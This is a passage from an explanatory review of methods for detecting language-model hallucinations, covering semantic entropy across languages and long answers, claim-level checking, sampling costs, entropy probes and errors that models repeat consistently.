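| Hindi | 36% | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Bengali | 29% | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Urdu | 30% | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Datta and colleagues correctly emphasize that detection got worse by much less than accuracy did, but comparing the two drops directly understates the loss in detection, because an AUROC of 0.5 is already chance. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell from 0.22 above chance to 0.16 above chance, a loss of about a quarter. German has plenty of training text but did no better than Urdu, so a shortage of text doesn't fully explain the loss.

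An AUROC of 0.66 is also less useful when most answers are wrong. If an office kept only the 20% of Bengali answers with the lowest entropy, about half of them would still be wrong, under the same bell-curve assumption as in the office example. A better model or a different source would help that office more than a flag would.

Some answers marked wrong were correct but spelled differently. The researchers marked an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer, which failed when a name had more than one accepted spelling, as Kingstown does in Bengali. This rule agreed with a human judge in about 95 percent of English cases and 88 percent of cases in other languages. Marking errors move an AUROC toward 0.5, so they could explain part of the gap between English and the other languages. Clustering by embeddings could explain another part, since two sentences that name different capitals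 may still have similar embeddings.

### Matching numbers in financial answers

Answers in finance are often figures, which software can compare without judging entailment. *Detecting AI Hallucinations in Finance* (Singha, 2025) puts two answers in the same cluster if they mostly mention the same companies and people, agree on whether something rose or fell, and give numbers within 1 percent of each other. "$81.8 billion" and "$81.84 billion" then count as the same revenue, so rounding doesn't cause a false alarm.

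The rule can also merge answers that an analyst would treat as different. Earnings of $1.52 and $1.53 per share differ by less than 1 percent, but the extra cent could determine whether a company met its forecast. The years 2023 and 2024 differ by 0.05 percent, so the rule would match them too unless the software treats dates separately.

The paper's title says its method "cuts hallucination rate by 92%". This figure compares semantic entropy with a larger system that also measures how much the supplied evidence raises the probability of an answer, so it doesn't measure the effect of the number rule. The test used 100 questions about company filings and earnings calls, each with one correct answer and one false one. Half of the 200 answers were therefore wrong, and the errors were mostly artificial. Singha made the false answers by changing numbers by 10 to 50 percent, swapping names, reversing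 claims or adding invented facts.

The 92 percent applies only when the system keeps the 30 percent of answers it considers safest, or 60 of the 200. Of these, 3.3 percent were wrong with the full system and 43.3 percent with semantic entropy alone, which works out at 2 answers and 26. When the system kept 90 percent of the answers, the error rates were 44.4 and 51.1 percent, a reduction of 13 percent. (No method could have done better at that cut-off, because removing 20 answers leaves at least 80 errors among the other 180.)

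The comparison with semantic entropy is unfair for a more basic reason. Singha calculates entropy from new samples for a question and its evidence, and the correct and false answers in each pair share both. Semantic entropy therefore cannot tell them apart, and its AUROC should be about 0.50 however good the method is, which matches the 0.50 Singha reports. The full system, by contrast, penalizes answers that contradict the evidence, and many of the false answers were written to contradict it. Singha acknowledges that this may inflate the result and calls the work a controlled study of a mechanism.

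The experiment does not show whether matching numbers reduces false alarms. A test would need to group real model answers twice, once by the 1 percent rule and once by an entailment judge, and have people check the cases where the groupings differ.

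## Can these checks find false claims in long answers?

A long answer can contain twenty claims of which three are false. A single score for the whole text doesn't show a reviewer which three. The score can also be misleading, because two samples of a long answer rarely mean exactly the same thing. One biography of a scientist might cover her family and then her research, while another starts with her education and never mentions her family. Neither entails the other, so the two-way test puts them in separate clusters. Ten such biographies would get an entropy of 2.30, the maximum for ten samples, even if every statement in them were true.

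Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem. When Farquhar and colleagues had a model rewrite a sentence from the text before it, the new sentence was often about something else, such as a person's profession instead of their family. This variation reflected uncertainty about which fact to mention next, so it was weak evidence of whether the model would get the facts right.

In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write biographies of 500 people, then compared several scores with the share of each biography's claims that were correct. Semantic entropy computed on whole biographies had a correlation of 0.31 to 0.47 with that share, depending on the model. Scoring each claim separately and averaging the results raised the correlation to between 0.56 and 0.73.

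### Turning claims into questions

Farquhar and colleagues' solution in the *Nature* paper was to turn one long answer into many short ones:

1. A language model splits the text into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The model that wrote the text answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. For each question, the software computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three new answers and the original claim.
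5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

The instructions for writing questions rule out yes-or-no questions and the use of specific facts from the claim. The researchers asked for the questions in two batches of three, because a single batch sometimes missed an obvious part of the claim. They asked for very short answers because GPT-4 otherwise gave long, heavily hedged ones.

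Suppose a biography of Maria Keller, the invented chemist, contains the claim "Keller was born in Vienna". Three of the six questions might go like this:

| Question | New answers | Split, including the claim | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Keller born? | Vienna, Graz, Vienna | 3/1 | 0.56 |
| Which city was Keller's birthplace? | Graz, Vienna, Linz | 2/1/1 | 1.04 |
| In which country was Keller born? | Austria, Austria, Austria | 4 | 0 |
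| Average | | | 0.53 |

The last question gets an entropy of 0 only because the matching rule for biographies is looser and accepts entailment in one direction. The strict rule would have separated the claim from the answers and raised the average to 0.72. Farquhar and colleagues loosened the rule because the small DeBERTa model they used to judge matches in this task tended to miss some.

Including the original claim helps when the new answers agree with one another but not with the text. If all three new answers were "Graz", their entropy would be 0, and adding the claim would raise it to 0.56. But the entropy is also 0.56 in the first row of the table, where two of the three new answers support the claim. The procedure therefore gives the same score to a claim the model contradicts in all three new answers as to one it contradicts in only one. SelfCheckGPT's sentence scores would separate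 these cases because they measure how many samples support each sentence.

GPT-4 also declined to answer many of the questions, which the open models in the other experiments rarely did. The researchers therefore added the rule that treats frequent refusals as maximum uncertainty.

### The FactualBio test

To test the procedure, Farquhar and colleagues created FactualBio, a set of biographies that GPT-4 wrote about 21 people. Each person had a Wikipedia page but little detailed coverage elsewhere, so the biographies were likely to mix correct details with fabricated ones. The researchers labelled all 150 claims in the biographies by hand and found that 45 of them, or 30 percent, were wrong.

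The study compared semantic entropy with two other scores. For the simpler one, GPT-4 was shown the claim and the text before it, then asked whether the claim was likely to be true. For the other, a version of P(True), GPT-4 saw a question, the newly generated answers and the original claim, and judged ten times whether the claim was true. The score was the share of "yes" verdicts. Naive entropy and the classifier on hidden states could not be included because of the limits on access to GPT-4 at the time.

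Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC and AURAC than either alternative. Accuracy was slightly higher with P(True) once 20 percent of the claims had been set aside. Semantic entropy was therefore the better choice for someone with time to check only the 30 most doubtful claims, but for a longer list the choice made little difference.

This is encouraging, but the test was small. With 45 wrong claims and 105 correct ones, an AUROC of about 0.80 would have a margin of error of roughly ±0.08. The true margin is probably wider, because claims from the same biography aren't independent. The test also used only one kind of text, from one model.

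Farquhar and colleagues identify question writing as the main source of errors. A question that doesn't address the claim can raise the entropy even when the model's answers agree. If the question for the Vienna claim were "When was Keller born?", the model might answer "1902" three times. The claim contains no year, so it would form its own cluster, and the entropy would be 0.56.

### Asking questions or comparing whole answers

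Bouchard and colleagues tested the question-based approach on a much larger scale and got poor results. Besides the biographies, they used 400 requests for facts about chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains. The five models were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 2.5 Flash split each answer into about 25 claims and graded each claim against the relevant Wikipedia article.

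The simplest alternative draws ten more complete answers to the original request and averages the probability that each one entails the claim. Another builds a network linking every claim to the answers that entail it, and assigns higher confidence to claims near the center. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models.

| Score | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment by whole answers | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
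| Network of claims and answers (closeness) | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Model's stated confidence in the claim | 0.59–0.69 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Semantic entropy of answers to a question | 0.59–0.63 | 0.54–0.57 |

Semantic entropy came last on both sets, behind having the model state its confidence. Bouchard and colleagues blame the size of the claims. One of theirs was "Katherine Ryan was an actor." The natural question is what Ryan's profession was, but Ryan is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so a model that knows all this can give a different correct answer each time. A question narrow enough to have only one answer, such as whether Ryan was an actor, reveals the answer. The full sentence lists all five professions and can be turned into a much better question. Semantic entropy did better on whole sentences from the biographies, at 0.63 to 0.69, although sentences were harder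 than claims for the other methods.

The study doesn't directly test the *Nature* procedure, because Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims, each containing several small facts, and wrote six questions per claim, while Bouchard and colleagues wrote one. Still, an approach that depends this much on how someone divides the text is risky to use without first testing it on the kind of text it will check.

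Comparing claims with whole answers is simpler, and five samples were usually enough. Results also depend on how the comparison treats samples that don't mention a claim. SelfCheckGPT's entailment score mostly ignores them, but Bouchard and colleagues got better results in all ten combinations of model and question set by counting them as a lack of support. This suggests that a detail that appears in only one of eleven biographies is more likely to be made up.

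Bouchard and colleagues also tried deleting doubtful claims automatically. Removing the least certain half of Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographical claims raised accuracy from 72 to about 90 percent. Out of 100 claims, this would delete about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also 27 true ones. A human reviewer who checked the same half instead would find about four fifths of the errors without losing any true claims. Bouchard and colleagues also warn that filtering makes an answer look more confident than the original and hides the doubts from the reader. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) builds a similar filter into the model by training it to rate its confidence in each claim as it reasons and to leave out the doubtful ones.

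### When one false claim leads to another

All of these methods work only if the samples differ when the model doesn't know a fact. In a long answer, however, the model also builds on what it has already written. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) gives the example of a model that gets a person's profession wrong and then invents a whole life story to fit. Its sampled biographies were very similar, even though they were based on false information. When the researchers asked about the profession on its own, in a separate session, the answers were inconsistent.

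*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) looked for this effect in four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models wrote long answers on 401 topics, and Claude split the answers into claims and checked them with access to web search. Chakrabarti then compared the semantic entropy of the first false claim in an answer with that of false claims that directly followed another.

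| Model | Entropy, first false claim | Entropy, following false claims | Number of first false claims | Number of following false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.365 | 0.264 | 763 | 4,588 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.296 | 0.204 | 737 | 2,754 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.306 | 0.203 | 708 | 2,110 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.255 | 0.167 | 650 | 1,448 |

Entropy was 28 to 34 percent lower on later false claims than on the first false claim in an answer. Later false claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858), partly because an answer can have only one first false claim but many later ones. The ratio of later to first false claims fell from 6.0 for the smallest model to 2.2 for the largest.

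#### The proposed mechanism

Chakrabarti attributes this to the model conditioning on its own mistake. The model samples a token that it has little basis for, and every later prediction depends on that token. If a biography has just called Keller a physicist, for example, the model can assign a high probability to a physics department coming next.

The token probabilities fit this account. The entropy of the model's next-token distribution jumped at the start of the first false claim, but lost half of that rise within one token. Disagreement with a larger Qwen3 model, which Chakrabarti used as a reference, took about three to five tokens to fall by half. So the model's uncertainty had mostly faded while the disagreement persisted.

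False claims also tended to come in runs. In answers with both true and false claims, the 8B model's next claim was false 50 percent of the time after a false claim and 29 percent of the time after a true one. For the 0.6B model, the figures were 80 and 74 percent. This could partly be because neighboring claims are often about the same topic. A model that is accurate about a scientist's research but not about her childhood will make several mistakes in a row about her childhood, whether or not one mistake leads to the next.

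One experiment gives some evidence that the errors are not just gaps in knowledge. While the models were writing, Chakrabarti lowered the probability of tokens on which the model's disagreement with the larger one was far from its average. In the best setting for each of six models, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent. These figures are an upper limit on what such a method could do, because it needs a stronger model running alongside and Chakrabarti chose the best setting after seeing the results.

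#### What the lower scores mean

The mechanism doesn't directly explain the lower semantic entropy. Chakrabarti computed the entropy from 25 new answers to the original prompt, which the model wrote without seeing the false statement in the answer under review. One possible explanation is that the model made the same mistake in many of the new answers, as in Fan and colleagues' example.

Chakrabarti sorted the 25 answers into three groups, according to whether they entailed the claim, contradicted it or did neither, and computed the entropy of the groups. An answer that never mentions the subject goes in the last group. If 24 answers don't mention the subject and one contradicts the claim, the entropy is 0.17, which is also the average for the 8B model's following false claims. If none of the 25 mentions it, the entropy is 0. Claims that elaborate on an earlier mistake may be so specific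 that few other answers mention them. In that case the entropy is low because most answers don't mention the claim, not because the model is confident, and a method that counts the lack of a mention as a lack of support could still flag the claim.

The lower average score of later false claims doesn't show that they are harder to detect. AUROC depends on how false claims rank against true ones, and Chakrabarti compares false claims only with other false claims. Suppose true claims average 0.15 early in an answer and 0.05 later. The later false claims, at 0.167, would then stand out at least as well as the first one did at 0.255. If true claims average 0.15 throughout, the later false claims would be much harder to find. A fixed threshold, however, would probably catch fewer of the later false claims than of the first ones. Chakrabarti acknowledges that the study doesn't compare the performance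 of detectors.

The mechanism could affect the *Nature* procedure more than Chakrabarti's version of semantic entropy. The procedure's prompt for new answers includes the text written so far, so a prompt asking about Keller's career would also contain the false statement that she was a physicist. Chakrabarti didn't test that procedure, but the obvious precaution is to ask the questions without the surrounding text.

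### Asking without the context

Fan and colleagues' method checks long answers claim by claim. The model writes five long answers, splits them into claims and writes up to three questions for each claim. It then answers the questions in a separate session, without seeing the original text, and estimates how far the new answers contradict the claim and the claims before it. The result is a faithfulness score F, which is 1 if there is no contradiction.

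The method also carries doubt forward. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the claims in order, the doubt attached to claim i is

W(cᵢ) = Σ (1 − F(cⱼ)) × e^(−λ(i − j)), for every j up to i

where λ controls how quickly the doubt fades. Suppose the first claim has a faithfulness of 0.4, the next two have a faithfulness of 1, and doubt halves with each step. The three claims then get doubts of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.15, so the later claims inherit some suspicion from the first.

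In their printed formula, Fan and colleagues multiply W by the share of the five long answers that support the claim. That can't be quite right, because a claim that no answer supports would get an uncertainty score of zero. In the experiments, they presumably used the share of answers that fail to support the claim.

The test covered six models, using biographies of 50 people from the FActScore set and 50 topics from LongFact, a collection of prompts on many subjects. The method's average AUROC was 0.864 on the biographies and 0.740 on LongFact. Using only the share of supporting answers gave 0.833 and 0.723. The gain is consistent but small, given that a GPT-4o biography needed an average of 133 extra short answers.

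Carrying doubt forward contributed little of that gain. When Fan and colleagues left it out on four models, the average fell from 0.856 to 0.849 on biographies and from 0.738 to 0.733 on LongFact. Most of the improvement seems to come from asking the questions out of context. If false claims usually caused the ones after them, one might expect treating the later claims with suspicion to help more, although this formula may just be a poor way of doing it.

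### Long answers are harder than short ones

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested 19 uncertainty methods and found that the ones they adapted to long answers worked less well on long answers than on short ones. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested semantic entropy on both short and long answers. They looked for false entities, such as names, dates and citations, and compared semantic entropy with probes trained on the model's activations. The stronger type of probe also adds a small set of trainable weights (LoRA adapters) to the model.

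The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B, then Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers did not train the probes on HealthBench, a set of medical prompts.

| Score | TriviaQA (short) | LongFact (long) | HealthBench (long) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.91 / 0.81 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.60 |
| Perplexity | 0.90 / 0.81 | 0.76 / 0.71 | 0.65 / 0.64 |
| Simple probe | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.86 / 0.87 |
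| Probe with LoRA adapters | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.90 / 0.91 |

Semantic entropy lost 10 to 26 points on long text, while the probes lost much less. However, the probes need labelled examples, preferably long ones, because probes trained only on short answers scored about 10 points lower on long text than probes trained on long answers.

Part of the probes' lead may come from the labels. Claude 4 Sonnet, using web search, labelled both the training data and the long test answers, so a probe could learn some of that model's labelling biases as well as the difference between true and false. Its labels matched a person's on 84 percent of 50 entities. In a separate check, it found 81 percent of the errors that the researchers had planted and wrongly flagged 16 percent of the entities they hadn't changed. The probes are also less suited to errors that involve no false entity, such as a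 sentence that wrongly connects two real people.

Obeso and colleagues don't consider even their best probes reliable enough for high-stakes use. Suppose a set of long answers contains 1,000 entities, 100 of them false, and a reviewer can accept false alarms on 10 percent of the correct ones. At the rates measured on LongFact, the best probes would flag about 70 false entities and 90 correct ones. With the same number of false alarms, semantic entropy would flag 27 false entities for the smaller model and 39 for the larger one.

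## What do the checks cost, and how can the cost be cut?

Every check based on sampling requires a model to answer the same question more than once. In their blog post, Farquhar and colleagues estimate that semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much computation as answering once. They argue this is often worthwhile, because a short answer costs so little that the check adds only pennies. Ten times the computation is harder to justify for a reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens before it replies.

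### Counting the work

Drawing ten samples takes ten generations, and testing all 45 pairs for entailment in both directions would take another 90 calls to the judge.

Greedy clustering usually needs far fewer comparisons, because it compares a new answer with only one member of each existing cluster. When all ten answers agree, it makes nine comparisons, or 18 calls. For the sotorasib samples that split into clusters of six, three and one, it makes between 12 and 22 comparisons, depending on the order of the answers. It needs all 45 only if no two answers match. Kuhn and colleagues found only a few clusters on average among ten answers, so the worst case should be rare. Software can save more calls by matching identical texts without the judge, and by skipping the second direction of a comparison when the first fails.

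The compute needed also depends on the size of the judge. The DeBERTa judge has 1.5 billion parameters, and Kuhn and colleagues report that it compares a pair of answers in much less time than their main model takes to generate one token. With a judge that small, nearly all the compute goes to generating the samples.

Long answers take much more work to check. For biographies, Farquhar and colleagues generated three answers to each of six questions, or 18 answers per claim. The 150 claims in FactualBio therefore require 2,700 answers, or about 129 for each short biography. Writing the questions takes another 300 prompts, two per claim.

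### What the samples cost

Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for its most capable generally available model for technical work, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The table applies these rates to two invented questions: a short one with a one-sentence answer and no reasoning, and a long one that needs an extended chain of reasoning, counted as output.

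| | Short question | Long reasoning question |
|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 50 | 2,000 |
| Output tokens | 25 | 20,000 |
| One answer | $0.0014 | $0.82 |
| Ten more samples | $0.014 | $8.16 |
| Ten more samples for each of 1,000 questions | $14 | $8,160 |

The office that receives 1,000 short answers could easily afford $14 a day to sample for all of them. The $8.16 for the long question would also pay someone who earns $40 an hour to spend 12 minutes on the answer, which may be a better use of the money.

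These figures exclude the cost of the judge, the model that compares the short answers. If the office uses the same expensive model for judging, with about 120 input tokens and 3 output tokens per call, each call costs about a tenth of a cent, almost as much as an answer. Even if all ten samples agree, the 18 calls cost $0.019, more than the samples did, and the whole check costs about 24 times as much as the original answer. The estimate of ten times is therefore realistic only with a cheap judge.

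Checking a biography claim by claim is expensive for a similar reason. The new answers are a few words long, but each prompt includes the text written so far. The 2,700 answers for FactualBio would cost $3.78 at 150 input tokens and 5 output tokens each, while writing the 21 biographies would cost about 10 cents.

Batch discounts suit repeated sampling. On Anthropic's rate card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, batch processing costs half the standard price. Batches take longer to come back, but this hardly matters if reviewers will look at the answers the next day.

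Caching saves money when the prompt is long, because all the samples share it. Reading a stored prompt costs $0.20 per million tokens with Claude Fable 5.2, one fortieth of the normal price. Ten more 200-token answers about a 100,000-token contract would cost about $0.28 instead of $8.08, plus the cost of storing the prompt. Caching saves almost nothing on the long reasoning question, where 98 percent of the cost is output.

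### How many samples are enough?

Farquhar and colleagues advise in their blog post that about five samples are plenty, although they used ten in their experiments. The right number depends on how consistently the model repeats the same error. If it gives the same wrong answer with probability p on each independent draw, the probability that all M samples agree on that answer is p^M.

| p | 5 samples agree | 10 samples agree | 20 samples agree | Samples needed for a 95% chance of a different answer |
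|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.001 | <0.001 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.03 | <0.001 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 29 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 299 |

Five samples are enough to expose nearly all the errors that a model makes only half the time. More samples help most with errors that the model makes often but not nearly every time. If it makes an error 90 percent of the time, going from five samples to 20 reduces the chance of seeing no disagreement from 59 to 12 percent. If it makes the error 99 percent of the time, that chance is still 82 percent with 20 samples. Getting it below 5 percent would take 299 samples, which would cost far too much for routine use.

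More samples also produce more disagreement on questions the model usually gets right. If it gives the correct answer 95 percent of the time, there is a 23 percent chance that at least one of five samples differs, and a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 does. An office that flags any disagreement would therefore get more false alarms as it adds samples. The extra samples give a more precise estimate of how consistent the model is, but that precision is useful only as far as consistency differs between right and wrong answers, so the returns have to diminish.

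Ciosek and colleagues tested small numbers of samples on three models and four question sets. On average, discrete semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.68 with two samples and 0.76 with five. Two samples give a very coarse score. They either agree or differ, so the entropy can only be 0 or 0.69, whereas five samples allow seven values.

Beyond that, the gains are smaller. Manakul and colleagues measured how closely SelfCheckGPT's ranking of whole passages matched a ranking based on human labels, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. Increasing the number of samples from four to 20 raised the prompt version's score by only 1.9 points, from 76.4 to 78.3. Changing the judge from GPT-3 to ChatGPT added almost as much, raising the score with four samples from 74.7 to 76.4. The version that counts tokens needed the most samples before its performance levelled off.

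More samples don't always help. *FactSelfCheck* (2025), which introduces a method for checking individual facts, reports that on one of its two datasets, detection of false sentences got worse as the number of samples rose from 1 to 20. According to the paper, scores based on few samples are too high because normal variation counts as a sign of error. This explanation seems incomplete, since raising every score equally wouldn't change how the sentences rank.

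*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) points out that models trained to follow instructions may give answers that vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain. For such a model, p is close to 1 on many of its errors, so drawing more samples raises the cost but does little to help detect them.

### Grouping answers without a judge

*Embedding Semantic Entropy* reduces the cost of comparing answers by computing one embedding per answer, so ten samples need ten embeddings instead of 18 to 90 calls to a judge. It then tries different numbers of clusters and chooses a grouping whose clusters are compact and far apart. Each cluster has one of the answers at its center, which a reviewer could read as a summary of the cluster.

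The new method had the best AUROC, or tied for it, in 15 of 20 combinations of model and question set, but its lead over ordinary semantic entropy was tiny. With Llama 2 7B, its AUROC averaged 0.818 over the five question sets, against 0.815 for semantic entropy. With Falcon 7B, the averages were 0.746 and 0.740. The researchers tuned two of the new method's settings for each model and question set to maximize AUROC, which requires questions with known answers. Semantic entropy doesn't need this tuning, so the comparison probably favors the new method.

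The method could also raise false alarms. As described in the paper, the algorithm always forms at least two clusters unless all the embeddings are practically identical, so ten correct answers with slightly different wording would never get an entropy of zero. Because the method still needs ten samples, an office that already uses a small entailment judge would save very little by switching.

### Adjusting the number of samples to the question

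Reducing the number of samples saves more money. Ciosek and colleagues do this with a Bayesian estimator, which starts with a rough estimate of how the model's answers are distributed and updates it after each sample. Sampling stops once the entropy estimate is precise enough, so questions with less certain estimates get more samples.

If the first two samples for the sotorasib question both name KRAS G12C, discrete semantic entropy is already 0, the same as it would be after ten matching samples. The Bayesian estimator treats two samples as weak evidence. It averages the entropy over every way the model's probability could be divided among the possible meanings, giving more weight to the divisions that fit the samples better.

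If cⱼ samples have meaning j, the estimator assigns that meaning a weight aⱼ = α + cⱼ, where α is a small constant that represents the belief before any sampling. With A for the sum of the weights, the expected entropy is

E[H] = ψ(A + 1) − Σ (aⱼ / A) ψ(aⱼ + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, a smooth relative of the logarithm. With two possible meanings and α = 1, this gives 0.46 after two matching samples, 0.35 after five and 0.25 after ten. The estimate falls gradually as evidence builds up.

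The estimator also uses the probabilities of the sampled texts. If the model assigned a probability of 0.8 to the exact text "KRAS G12C", the meaning it expresses must have at least 80 percent of the total probability. With two possible meanings, the entropy then can't be above 0.50. This constraint makes the estimator useful even with a single sample, when there are no other answers to compare. Ciosek and colleagues describe it as key to their results.

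With two samples per question, the Bayesian estimator had an average AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.68 for both the discrete and the standard length-normalized versions. With five samples its lead was much smaller, at 0.78 against 0.76 and 0.77. Letting the number of samples vary between questions improved the results further. Overall, Ciosek and colleagues report that the method needs only 53 percent of the samples that Farquhar and colleagues used to reach the same AUROC. (An earlier version of their paper gave 59 percent.)

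At that rate, sampling for the long reasoning question would cost about $4.30 instead of $8.16. But the method would probably lose much of its advantage on such questions, where sampling is most expensive, because the constraint is weak for long texts. Any exact wording of a long answer has a very low probability, so observing it once gives almost no information about the total probability of its meaning.

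The estimator has some other costs:

- It needs token probabilities, which not every company provides.
- It needs an initial belief about how many meanings a question can have. Ciosek and colleagues set aside 200 questions from each set to estimate this, with 100 answers available for each question. An office that generated as many would spend 20,000 samples before it saved any. Saving 4.7 of every ten samples, it would recover them after about 4,300 questions.
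- Adaptive sampling can be slower. Software can request ten samples at the same time, but it has to wait for earlier results before it can decide whether to draw more.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *Efficient Hallucination Detection*. Their method also stops when the estimate is precise enough, but it perturbs the sampling to explore meanings that might otherwise take many draws to appear. It then corrects for the changed odds with importance sampling, a standard technique. This could help a great deal at p = 0.9, where an ordinary sampler needs 29 draws to be fairly sure of finding a different answer.

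Sun and colleagues report that their method needs about 50 percent fewer samples than existing methods when the budget is small, and that it improves AUROC by an average of 12.6 percent with the same number of samples. They tested it on four question-answering sets, so its value for long reasoning is uncertain.

### Predicting the score from one answer

Once trained, a probe can avoid almost all repeated sampling. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict semantic entropy from a model's hidden states. If those states already reflect the model's uncertainty about meaning, the probe can estimate it without sampling other answers.

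Training a probe takes four steps:

1. For each training question, the model writes one answer by choosing the most likely token at every step, and the software saves a hidden state.
2. The model then generates ten more answers at temperature 1, and the software computes their discrete semantic entropy.
3. The software labels each question "high" or "low" entropy. It picks the dividing line that keeps the scores in each group as close as possible to the group's average.
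4. A logistic regression learns to predict the label from the hidden state.

If h is the hidden state, and w and b are the weights and constant learned in training, the predicted probability of high entropy is

P(high) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Running the probe takes almost no time compared with generating an answer. Training it still requires ten sampled answers per question, but nobody has to supply the correct answers, so an office could train a probe on its own questions.

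Kossen and colleagues tested the probes on models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. For short answers, the probes distinguished high entropy from low with an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and question set. The AUROC was only slightly lower when the probes used the hidden state at the end of the question, before the model had generated anything. A system could therefore decline a question the probe flags, or send it to a person, before generating an answer.

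Some of the highest scores were on BioASQ, where Kossen and colleagues think the probe for Llama 2 7B did well partly by recognizing yes-or-no questions. The dataset contains many of these, and they tend to have low entropy because they have few possible answers.

Another experiment suggests that the probes also detect real changes in uncertainty. Adding passages that contained the answers to TriviaQA questions raised Llama 2 7B's accuracy from 26 to 78 percent and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predicted probability of high entropy, which was around 0.9 for most questions without them, also fell, even though the probe's training data had included no passages.

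On question sets that resembled the training data, probes trained to predict semantic entropy found wrong answers about as well as probes trained directly on correctness, with average differences from −2.0 to +2.8 AUROC points. On question sets left out of training, the entropy probes did better by 2.2 to 10.5 points, depending on the model and the length of the answers. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is easier to predict from hidden states because it is a property of the model, while correctness also depends on facts outside it.

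The probes still found fewer errors than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. They need access to hidden states, which rules out most commercial models, and each new model needs a new probe. A probe also gives a reviewer only a number, without clusters of answers.

An office that runs its own model could apply a probe to all 1,000 answers and draw samples only for the 300 with the highest predicted entropy. That would take 3,000 more samples instead of 10,000, and the reviewer would still see clusters for the most doubtful cases. However, the probe might give a low score to a confabulation that sampling would have exposed.

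Token probabilities can also be used to score a single answer, without hidden states. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) computes the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at every step, then takes the average and the maximum over the answer. For each of these two figures, the method finds the share of answers in a calibration set that have a lower value. The score is the geometric mean of the two shares. If the average is higher than in 90 percent of the calibration answers and the maximum is higher than in 40 percent, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6.

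This approach does not group answers by meaning, so calibration shows how unusual an answer's entropy is, but not whether it reflects doubt about the wording or about the fact. Before replacing sampling with such a score, an office should therefore test it on answers that people have marked.

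## Why do the checks miss errors that a model repeats?

Drawing more samples exposes an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* describes an example from SQuAD in which a model was asked what color uniforms the Denver Broncos, an American football team, wore in Super Bowl 50. It answered "Orange" in all nine samples, but the team wore white. The model also answered "Water" nine times when asked what substance yields oxygen and hydrogen through electrolysis, and that answer is correct.

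In both cases the nine answers form one cluster, so the semantic entropy is 0. Other consistency checks have the same problem, because nothing in the text of the samples distinguishes the error from the fact. Both answers have a vote share of 100 percent, and SelfCheckGPT would find that every other sample supports each answer.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in *Nature* that their method "does not help when LLM outputs are systematically bad," and they don't count such errors as confabulations.

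### The AUROC on repeated errors

An error that the model repeats in every sample can tie with a correct answer but never rank above one. In a test with only such errors, let q be the share of correct answers that also score 0. A random pair of a wrong and a correct answer then ties with probability q, and in every other pair the correct answer has the higher uncertainty score. Therefore

AUROC = q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0 = q/2

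Even if every correct answer scored 0, the AUROC would be only 0.5. If 90 percent did, it would be 0.45, which is worse than chance, because the score would flag only correct answers.

Reversing the score wouldn't help. It would move repeated errors to the top of the review queue, but most correct answers would tie with them, and confabulations would move to the bottom.

### Do larger models repeat fewer errors?

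Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common these errors are. They took each model's answer at temperature 0 and had another model, Llama 3.1 70B, mark it. For each wrong answer, they drew 15 more answers to the same question at temperature 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if an entailment model judged all 16 answers to have the same meaning, and inconsistent otherwise.

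The study tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from TriviaQA and SciQ, a set of science questions. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models got larger, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly.

Even if the total number of self-consistent errors stays level, the questions behind them may change. A larger model may correct some of the errors that a smaller one repeats, and start repeating a single wrong answer to questions where the smaller model's wrong answers varied. Either way, self-consistent errors make up a growing share of the errors that remain.

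*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning* reports that even Llama 3 8B, a fairly small model, gave the same text in all ten runs for about 12 percent of its errors on SQuAD. Counting errors that the model repeated in different words would raise this figure.

### How well do other methods detect them?

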